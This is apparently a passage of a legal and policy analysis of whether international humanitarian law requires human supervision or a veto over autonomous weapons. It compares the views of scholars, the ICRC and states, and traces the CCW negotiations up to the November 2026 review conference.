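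A supervisor with a veto can also show mercy, but has to act before the weapon strikes. When each strike requires approval, someone has to choose to kill each time. This is true only if that person has time to think about the choice, and an officer who reviews three names a minute hardly does.

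## Whether the law requires a human veto or treats it as enough

The lawyers in this debate disagree mainly over whether the law requires a human veto, meaning that a supervisor can stop every strike. Almost none of them thinks a veto is enough by itself to make an attack lawful. Several also think the law doesn't require one, so an attack could be lawful even if nobody can stop the weapon once it is active. These two views are consistent.

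### Lawyers who ask only whether the attack complies

Schmitt and Thurnher think that existing law requires neither approval of each strike nor a veto. In their view, people who use an autonomous weapon still make the judgements the law requires, but they make some of them earlier. First, somebody decides how much doubt and civilian harm to allow, and sets the weapon accordingly. For example, the weapon might attack a tank only if it estimates that the attack will kill no more than one civilian. A commander then decides whether a weapon with these settings is suitable for a particular place. After launch, the weapon checks whether it has reached a limit at which it must break off or get guidance from a person.

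The legal test is whether the commander's decision to use the weapon was reasonable. Schmitt and Thurnher expect that decision to become less reasonable the longer the weapon operates after a person last adjusted its settings. A commander may know when people in a district usually travel to market, but that knowledge soon goes out of date if refugees arrive. Someone with a radio link to the weapon could then tighten its settings. The link can therefore help the weapon comply with the law even if nobody is watching individual targets.

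The American law professor Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, reaches a similar conclusion from Article 57. He argues that the article prescribes an analysis that machines may one day carry out as well as people or better, and that the law should then require the best application possible, whether by a person or a machine. He quotes Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel at the time, who said in 2019 that "there is nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". For Ney, human control is useful if it helps to protect civilians.

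Jensen also points out that states disagree about how much human control the law demands, and infers that no such requirement currently exists. Disagreement is good evidence against a new customary rule, but it does not rule out a requirement under a treaty, because some states may be right about what the treaty means.

The wording of Article 57 gives Sari better support. It addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack" and does not forbid them to use machines to meet its requirements. Boothby, whom Sari quotes, calls the article "agnostic" about whether a person or a machine takes the precautions. Sassòli, whom Sari also quotes, accepts that the rules address humans, but would let those humans be far from the attack in time and place as long as they define the weapon's parameters and make sure it has the information to apply them. Sari adds that the French text, "ceux qui préparent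 ou décident une attaque", is not limited to natural persons, but this point is weak because the drafters were presumably thinking of officers.

All of these lawyers would restrict where or how an army uses autonomous weapons. Sassòli's condition about information is hard to meet if the targets are requisitioned lorries, because the weapon would need information about how the enemy is using each one. Boothby has written that autonomous attack decisions are unlikely to comply with the targeting rules for the foreseeable future, except in unusual places without civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher require the attacker to use, where feasible, every sensor that would make identification more reliable. They also say that an army may not use an autonomous weapon on its own if some outside means, such as a drone that first narrows down where the enemy is, would measurably improve identification and is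 militarily feasible. They do not mention supervisors here, but a person watching the weapon's video could also improve identification. Their rule could therefore require a supervisor in some attacks, even though they reject any general requirement.

Schmitt and Thurnher do not think that human involvement is enough either. They point to a 1994 incident in which two American F-15 fighters flew close to a pair of US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq to look at them, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down. The incident supports this modest claim, but it does not show that a machine would have done better.

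### Lawyers who want people to be able to intervene

The ICRC wants designers to make sure that users can follow what is happening and stop the weapon in time, because users otherwise can't fulfil their duty to cancel unlawful attacks.

A duty to cancel an attack does not automatically imply a duty to use weapons that can be recalled. Gunners do not break the law merely by firing an artillery shell, although nobody can call it back. The shell's short flight does not fully explain this. Schmitt and Thurnher mention an American cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles, which could be in the air for hours. Both weapons differ from an autonomous weapon because somebody has already chosen and checked the place they will hit. If nobody has done this, the case for being able to stop the weapon is much stronger.

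Even the ICRC does not insist on a veto in every case. It would accept a weapon that can destroy or neutralise itself and has a backup to deactivate it once it no longer serves its military purpose. These mechanisms limit how long civilians are in danger, but they would not protect the passengers of a bus that drives past in the first minute. They are a reasonable substitute for a veto only alongside the ICRC's other limits, especially the exclusion of places where civilians are present.

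The ICRC does not treat a veto as sufficient either. A stop button is a technical feature, and in the ICRC's view such features alone do not satisfy the duty to take precautions.

Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini proposed a graded model in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). It uses a scale that the roboticist Noel Sharkey had devised:

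1. A person chooses each target and starts each attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. Software selects and attacks targets with no human involvement.

The required level of human supervision depends on the weapon and how an army uses it. The stricter levels apply by default because people cannot be sure how an autonomous weapon will behave. States could agree on exceptions. At every acceptable level, a person must be able to prevent unlawful attacks if the weapon fails, there must be someone to hold responsible, and decisions about people's lives must remain with a moral agent.

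This model fits the evidence on supervision better than a single rule for all weapons, because a veto can be adequate over open sea and nearly useless on a busy road. But the default is a proposal about what the rule should be. Article 57 does not mention levels of control, and a state that has not agreed to such a scheme could reply that its duty is to do what is feasible.

In *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare* (2016), Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful because the law requires discretion and an automated system cannot exercise it. They draw on administrative law, under which an official who has to consider individual cases may not settle them all in advance with a rigid formula. They would therefore reject Schmitt and Thurnher's suggestion that people can exercise their judgement when they program the weapon.

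A veto would satisfy this argument only if the supervisor actually considered the target. A supervisor who lets a strike go ahead exercises discretion if they have studied the man on the screen, but not if they were busy with another screen.

The analogy with officials is strained, because soldiers who shell an enemy trench do not consider each man in it, and nobody thinks the law requires them to. The analogy is more persuasive for strikes on people whose status is in doubt, since the attacker must then decide about a particular person. Sari finds the argument's conclusion logically coherent but points out that most states do not share it.

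Shany and Shereshevsky's argument from a soldier's freedom to spare an enemy rests on human dignity. It can't rest on Article 57, which protects civilians and doesn't entitle a fighting soldier to mercy. Schmitt and Thurnher answer a related argument about compassion by pointing out that emotions restrain some soldiers and drive others to atrocities, as in Rwanda and the Balkans. This is a fair reply to the claim that people are gentler than machines, but it doesn't answer Shany and Shereshevsky, who care whether anyone was free to refrain, however people tend to use that freedom.

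### Human involvement where it is feasible and helps

In Sari's view, the attacker must involve people when they can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine can, other things being equal. Sari therefore rejects both a general requirement of human involvement and the idea that such involvement makes no legal difference. Boothby applies the same reasoning to the choice of weapon. If a manned mission could meet the duty to verify and an autonomous one could not, the attacker should send the manned mission.

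On this view, whether the law requires a human depends on the facts of each attack. Sari contrasts this with an earlier book in which Amoroso interpreted the duty to verify as requiring human involvement in all circumstances. Sari accepts Amoroso's point that people can catch a machine's errors, but replies that they may take too long to do so.

Sari's test compares people with the machine, but an army could use both. Suppose software flags 1,000 vehicles, of which 980 are lawful targets and 20 are civilian, so it is right 98 per cent of the time. A supervisor with time to check them all classifies 90 per cent of each kind correctly. This is less reliable than the software, so Sari's wording does not seem to require a supervisor.

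| | Software alone | Software with a supervisor's veto |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicles struck | 20 | 2 |
| Lawful targets struck | 980 | 882 |
| Civilian share of all strikes | 2% | 0.2% |

The less reliable supervisor still prevents 18 of the 20 mistakes, because a veto can only remove strikes. It is not clear that an attacker who could have added this supervisor but did not has done "everything feasible". A better test would be whether adding a person improves on the machine alone. Schmitt and Thurnher treat outside means of identification the same way.

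The supervisor also vetoes 98 lawful strikes. This may not matter much if the targets are lorries in a depot that the army can attack tomorrow, but it matters a lot if they are launchers firing at a town. The example also assumes that the supervisor and the software make different mistakes. If the same type of bus fools both, the veto will prevent far fewer than 18.

Sari does not treat a veto as automatically sufficient either. If the supervisor has not looked at a target, everything depends on the machine's own checks.

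The table below summarises both answers. Some entries follow from an author's general argument, because few of these authors discuss a veto separately.

| Author | Must people be able to stop the weapon? | Is a veto enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Schmitt and Thurnher | No general requirement | No, the decision to use the weapon must also be reasonable |
| Jensen | No | No, the attack must comply in every other way |
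| Sassòli and Boothby | Not as a general rule | No |
| ICRC | Yes, unless the weapon can destroy or neutralise itself | No |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Yes, and usually more than a veto | Only in exceptions agreed by states |
| Lieblich and Benvenisti | Yes, and a person must use discretion | Only if the supervisor considers the target |
| Shany and Shereshevsky | Yes | Only if the supervisor has a real chance to refrain |
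| Sari | Where it is feasible and improves verification | Only if someone or something has verified the target |

### When the attacker chose a weapon that is too fast

An attacker chooses which weapon to use, which weakens the argument that a veto was not feasible because the weapon strikes two seconds after finding a target. An attacker could make this argument while accepting the duty to do everything feasible.

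The ICRC answers that the choice of a fast weapon is no excuse, because Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods of attack. The attacker may therefore have to use a weapon that lets a person intervene or leaves time to warn civilians. By the same reasoning, an attacker choosing between two autonomous weapons may have to take the one that a supervisor can deactivate quickly.

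Sari answers that a human check can slow an attack until its military advantage "essentially evaporates". Sari would let an army leave verification entirely to a machine if a human check would manifestly hinder the operation more than it would protect civilians. The machine must be able to meet the required standard of certainty, and the military benefit of relying on it must outweigh the likely harm to civilians.

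These answers conflict less than they seem to, because an attack can be hurried by either the attacker's choice of munition or the enemy's movements. Suppose a mobile rocket launcher needs four minutes to pack up and leave. One munition dives as soon as it recognises the launcher, while another can circle for 30 seconds as a supervisor studies the video. The delay hardly disadvantages the attacker, so the ICRC's argument applies and Sari's exception does not. If the launcher will be gone in 20 seconds, the urgency comes from the enemy, and a 30-second check would lose the target whichever munition the attacker used.

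On the first version, even Schmitt and Thurnher would probably side with the ICRC. They call the duty to choose the least harmful means the key to the whole controversy. They say the law forbids using an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would cause less civilian harm without lowering the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk.

The harder case is a slower weapon that is safer for civilians but slightly less effective. Suppose the fast munition has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the launcher and a 10 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle instead. With the slower one, the chances are 80 per cent and 2 per cent.

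Schmitt and Thurnher's test appears to permit the fast munition, because the alternative lowers the chance of success, although they accept that the rule is somewhat flexible. Sari's test does not settle the matter. The duty to involve a person does not clearly apply, because other things are not equal, but the military disadvantage does not manifestly outweigh the protection either. Given these figures, the ICRC would probably favour the slower munition, because humanitarian considerations also help determine what is feasible.

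That seems the best reading of "everything feasible". If a precaution stopped being feasible as soon as it put the attacker at any disadvantage, the duty would add very little to what a sensible commander would do anyway. The duty must still have a limit. If the slower munition destroyed the launcher only 10 per cent of the time, few people would call it a practicable alternative, and the launcher might go on to kill civilians elsewhere.

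The ICRC's argument also has a textual problem. The rule on choosing means and methods is about "incidental" civilian harm, and it is debatable whether harm to a bus is incidental when the weapon aimed at the bus by mistake. Boothby's argument avoids this problem because it starts from the duty to verify. If a slower weapon lets someone check whether the vehicle is a bus and a faster one does not, using the slower one may be part of doing everything feasible to verify the target.

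An army might also own only fast weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher compare an autonomous weapon with other "readily available" systems, so a commander with no slower weapon would bear little responsibility, though the state might still be responsible. Sari cites the legal scholar Kimberley Trapp, who infers from the duties in the Protocol that states must develop the means to gather information about targets, in proportion to their resources. If she is right, a rich state cannot claim that human checks are infeasible because it never bought the equipment for them. In many cases it would not need a different weapon, because its engineers could program a circling munition to wait before it dives.

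### A ship's missile defence

On a warship in the open sea, a gun such as the Phalanx may select an incoming missile only ten seconds before impact.

Schmitt and Thurnher would not require a veto over a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. The crew would still have to choose reasonable settings and, if civilian aircraft might be nearby, switch on any sensor that could distinguish them from military aircraft. For the ICRC, the missile is a military objective by nature, and crews can already intervene to stop such guns. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's model, states could accept a veto as enough here. By Sari's reasoning, having a person check each missile would add little certainty and might lead to the loss of the ship. Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument is weakest here, because the missile carries nobody whose status needs considering.

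All of them could therefore accept the gun, or at least have the least reason to object to it. But the crew still has no excuse for ignoring its supervisor's screen. A supervisor may be unable to veto a shot at a missile ten seconds away, but can see an airliner or a friendly helicopter approaching several minutes before it comes within range, and switch the gun off. This precaution is feasible and has little downside if no attack is under way. Even lawyers who do not require a veto over each target could hardly say that the crew may neglect it.

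### A munition searching a town

A munition might circle a town for an hour, searching for mobile rocket launchers among the lorries. A supervisor watches its video and has 20 seconds to veto each strike.

Schmitt and Thurnher hold that a weapon intended for places where civilians and combatants mix is unlawful by nature if it cannot tell them apart. If it can, they see no general need for a supervisor. But the commander would still have to show that an hour was not too long, given how quickly a town can change, and would have to use the supervisor if this was feasible and measurably improved identification. Boothby's doubts about autonomous attacks near civilians apply fully here.

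The ICRC would keep the munition out of the town whether or not a supervisor could veto its strikes. Rocket launchers are military by nature, but in cities they may be close to homes and hospitals. A strike can also harm people far from the explosion by damaging critical infrastructure, for example by cutting off a hospital's electricity. The supervisor would have to judge this harm as well as identify the launcher within 20 seconds.

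Sari's test leads to a result between these two. The munition can circle, so in most cases a person can feasibly study the vehicle before the munition dives. If this would improve verification, the attacker must arrange for it. A veto would be enough if the supervisor actually studied every target. If several munitions found targets at once, the commander would have to slow them down, add supervisors or require approval for each strike, unless the drawbacks of the delay were too great.

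Suppose the enemy then jams the video link. A commander who expected jamming knew before launch that the supervisor might be unable to check anything, and could have set the munition to break off if it lost contact. Sari might still allow the munition to continue if the launchers were firing on a crowded district and the software was reliable enough, but the ICRC would not have allowed the launch.

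Better software would widen this disagreement. If tests showed that the munition could distinguish rocket launchers from lorries more reliably than any supervisor, and that adding a supervisor no longer prevented any mistakes, Jensen would see no legal reason to keep one. Sari would agree, as long as the machine could also deal with the risk to people near the target. The ICRC would still object, because it holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful, however accurate the machine becomes.

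## What states have agreed and proposed on human supervision

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States discuss them mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. After more than ten years of talks, they have agreed on a description of autonomous weapons and on some wording about human control, but not on whether to write a treaty about them.

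### From the guiding principles to the draft text

In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles. Under these principles, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. "Human-machine interaction" should also ensure compliance with the law, with the amount needed depending on the weapon and the operational context. The principles do not mention target verification, doubt or a power to stop a strike, so an army that approves every strike and one that only programs its weapons carefully could both claim to follow them.

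The parties later asked the group for something more detailed. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the 2023 mandate was to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the text could become part of a treaty or a political declaration. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, started a "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists versions from 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026, followed by a draft report in July.

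The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

### Which weapons the description covers

The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The June 2026 wording, which Sari quotes, is almost the same. Under the December text, a weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets or, despite the word "lethal", if its users mean to destroy only objects.

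The group argued for a long time about whether to include "identify". It dropped the word in May 2025 and restored it in December. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists it among the most debated issues of the September 2025 session. If a weapon has to do all three things by itself, a government could argue that its weapon falls outside the description because a person did some of the identifying, for example by loading a library of radar signatures. The sentence about target parameters makes that argument harder to make. Sari would still remove "identify" because, he writes for the Lieber Institute, people and machines always share that task, even with a fully autonomous weapon.

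The description covers supervised weapons because it has no exception for weapons that somebody can stop. In den Bosch put his understanding on record before the report was adopted. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that what matters is what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A Phalanx in automatic mode can find and shoot a missile without anyone's help, so it is covered even though a sailor can switch it off.

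The description excludes weapons when people have already determined the specific target. In September this exclusion extended to a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch explained this as a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. A whole class of targets is not specific enough, and the same is true under the American Directive.

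| Weapon and how it is used | Inside the description? |
|---|---|
| Missile that homes on a target the pilot picked | No |
| Phalanx in automatic mode, with a supervisor | Yes |
| Drone with an autonomous mode, used with human approval for each strike | Unclear |
| Munitions sent against a tank formation that people have identified | No |
| Munitions sent to find any enemy tanks in an area | Yes |

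It is unclear whether the drone is included. It can act alone, which is a reason to include it, but the person who approves a strike has arguably determined the target.

The tank formation matters more for verification. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) describes an American missile designed to carry six submunitions, each able to search for armoured vehicles and attack one without human help. If an officer has picked out the formation, this missile falls outside the description of an autonomous weapon, even though nobody has decided which vehicle each submunition will hit. An ambulance may have joined the formation since the officer looked. Article 57 would still require the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the targets, but any additional rules states write for autonomous weapons would not apply.

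### Human judgement and control

Under the December draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law, including the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. States should bring this about through measures that include the following:

- having a human assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command;
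- limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements;
- preventing the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without a human;
- making sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself;
- keeping the weapon within a defined perimeter and using it only against "military objects".

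The item on deactivation comes closest to a veto, but it falls well short of requiring a supervisor who can stop each strike. Because of "and/or", a state could choose a weapon that nobody can stop, as long as it eventually shuts itself down. Even if people can deactivate the weapon, the item doesn't require anyone to watch its targets. None of the measures calls for human approval of each strike. Under the draft, states should also provide understandable interfaces and reduce automation bias "as much as possible", which would help a supervisor if there is one.

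Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said on 4 September that the text's references to control and judgement do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also read the measures as permitting autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. That seems a fair reading of the December list, since an army could take most of those measures before activating a weapon.

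The December draft mentions neither the rule on doubt nor target verification. The ICRC did not ask for either when it listed the July draft's omissions, and published accounts of the later versions do not indicate that states added them. The draft bans attacks on civilians and requires compliance with international humanitarian law as a whole, so a party to the Protocol must still treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. But in three years of drafting, states did not agree on whether engineers can turn that duty into a confidence threshold, or on what a supervisor must do about a target nobody has inspected.

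### The dispute over "context-appropriate"

According to Sari, delegations repeatedly objected that "context-appropriate" control is vague and that governments understand it differently. The objection has some force, because a commander whose munition is circling a town cannot tell from the phrase whether one supervisor may watch five screens.

Some states also deny that human control is a separate legal requirement. Turkey said the text's references to human control set no standard beyond existing law, and that even the paragraphs that use "must" only reflect duties a state already has. It added that accepting the text did not mean accepting those paragraphs as customary law. This makes it harder to cite the September consensus as evidence of a new customary duty to supervise.

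Supporters of the wording have answered in different ways. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) described the specific measures in the July draft as practical guidance that states must not lose. In another United Nations transcript, a delegation argued that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible if the weapon causes a violation or a war crime. Sari doubts that the group could produce a good definition and thinks a shallow one would be worse than none, because it could mislead governments writing their own detailed rules.

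The phrase is vague, but that alone is not a strong reason to reject it. "Feasible" in Article 57 is also vague, and armies make it specific through manuals, training and orders. Outsiders can judge whether a precaution was feasible partly because states have published how they interpret the word. States would need to publish their interpretations of "control" too, and Turkey's suggests that some might commit to very little.

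The measure on "assessment of legal obligations by a human" could mean that a human must answer for the assessment or that a human must carry out all of it. Sari accepts only the first meaning, because the second would make every autonomous weapon unlawful and leave states writing rules for weapons they had already banned. The difference matters a lot when a supervisor has four targets on the screen and time to inspect only one. The weapon's own checks might be enough for the other three if a human only has to answer for the assessment, but if a human has to make it, someone must have judged all four strikes, either then or, in the ICRC's view, before activation.

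### The ICRC's proposed limits

In August 2026 the ICRC urged states to begin treaty negotiations on the basis of the July draft, but proposed two additional clauses.

The first would ban autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of people, and those whose target profile represents people. The wording closely follows the 1997 mine-ban treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which these weapons would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces would use them, and that armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

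The second clause would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC wants to prevent, for example, a strike on a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while and then went back to carrying civilians. It complains that states removed an earlier restriction of this kind, and cites the line about "military objects" in the December draft. That line was looser than the ICRC's clause, because a bus is a military objective while it carries soldiers, but not by nature.

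These clauses would address the rule on doubt mainly by keeping the weapons away from doubtful cases. A weapon that may not target people does not have to classify a man with a spade as a civilian or a fighter, and one restricted to warships does not have to determine how the enemy is using a school. Some doubt would remain, since a machine can misidentify a civilian radar as a military one. The ICRC's other limits, on places where civilians are present, on how long the weapon operates and on the area it covers, are meant to reduce that risk, with supervision and timely deactivation as a further safeguard.

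The ban could restrict armies considerably. An army could not use an autonomous weapon against infantry in a trench, even if no civilian lived within 20 kilometres. The presumption of civilian status has little relevance there, so the case for the ban depends on protecting soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC accepts that some of its proposals go beyond existing law, which is why it wants a treaty.

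### American policy

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the American delegation said that the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

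The Congressional Research Service interprets the phrase as requiring human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. A commander could therefore meet the requirement by choosing the weapon, its settings and its search area. American policy does not generally require that anyone be able to veto an attack.

The Directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior review only if they defend against "materiel" targets, meaning objects and not people. An autonomous weapon that selected people as targets would need approval from senior officials, who must check, among other things, that its design allows appropriate human judgement. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

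| | December 2025 draft | ICRC's proposals | US Directive (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting people | No special ban | Banned | Possible after senior review |
| Targeting objects | "Military objects" | Military objectives by nature | Any lawful target, with senior review unless exempt |
| Area and duration | Limited, without figures | Limited, and only where there are no civilians | As commanders and operators intend |
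| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation, self-deactivation or both | Supervision and timely deactivation, with an exception for weapons that neutralise themselves | Clear procedures for deactivation, but no general duty to supervise |
| Rule on doubt | Not mentioned | Not in the proposed clauses | Not mentioned, but in the *Law of War Manual* |

The American column may soon be out of date, because the revision ordered in June 2026 still appears to be pending. A new version could reduce supervision or speed up approval, but American troops would still have their duties under customary law.

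### Russia and China

At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with the law, but said that each state should decide on its forms and methods. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. The United States prefers the word "judgment", but the practical result is similar because both governments want to decide for themselves how much human involvement is enough. It would be hard for an outsider to show that a state had failed to meet a standard it set for itself.

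China has focused more on whether people can stop the weapon. In a 2018 position paper for the talks, it listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon system: it is lethal, no human intervenes during the whole process, nobody can terminate it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 China contrasted such "unacceptable" weapons with acceptable ones, which humans can suspend at any time.

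On this approach, whether a weapon allows a veto is a large part of what separates weapons that states should ban from those they may keep. The CCW description covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons, so it includes far more. China's test is easy to state, but very few armies would want a weapon with all five characteristics, so a ban on such weapons would prohibit almost nothing. The test also depends on a link that an enemy can jam. In September 2026 China welcomed the group's report and said that it supported developing rules within the Convention by consensus.

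### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for the Seventh Review Conference, where they had to decide what to do with the group's work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of treaty negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol that year (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). The Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee then suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that Løvold cites as evidence of broad support for international controls.

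Support for a treaty, which is harder to agree on than a resolution, had also grown. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the rolling text. By the middle of the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report, names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons, while the United States favoured voluntary norms.

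The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", as quoted in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had objected to that word and settled on "elaborate", according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

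The expert group will do this work in 2027 and 2028. States put off until after the drafting the decision on whether the result will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Thöni called the outcome a significant achievement after more than a decade of talks. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The words "by consensus" may matter more than the difference between "elaborate" and "negotiate". The group could write a detailed rule on what a supervisor must be able to do, and a single state's objection in the final week could still remove it. Even if the wording survived, one state could later refuse to make it binding.

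Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to be ready to consider a process outside the Convention. States negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions that way. A majority could then agree on stricter rules without Russian or American consent, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it. The United States and Russia joined neither ban and would probably not join this treaty either.
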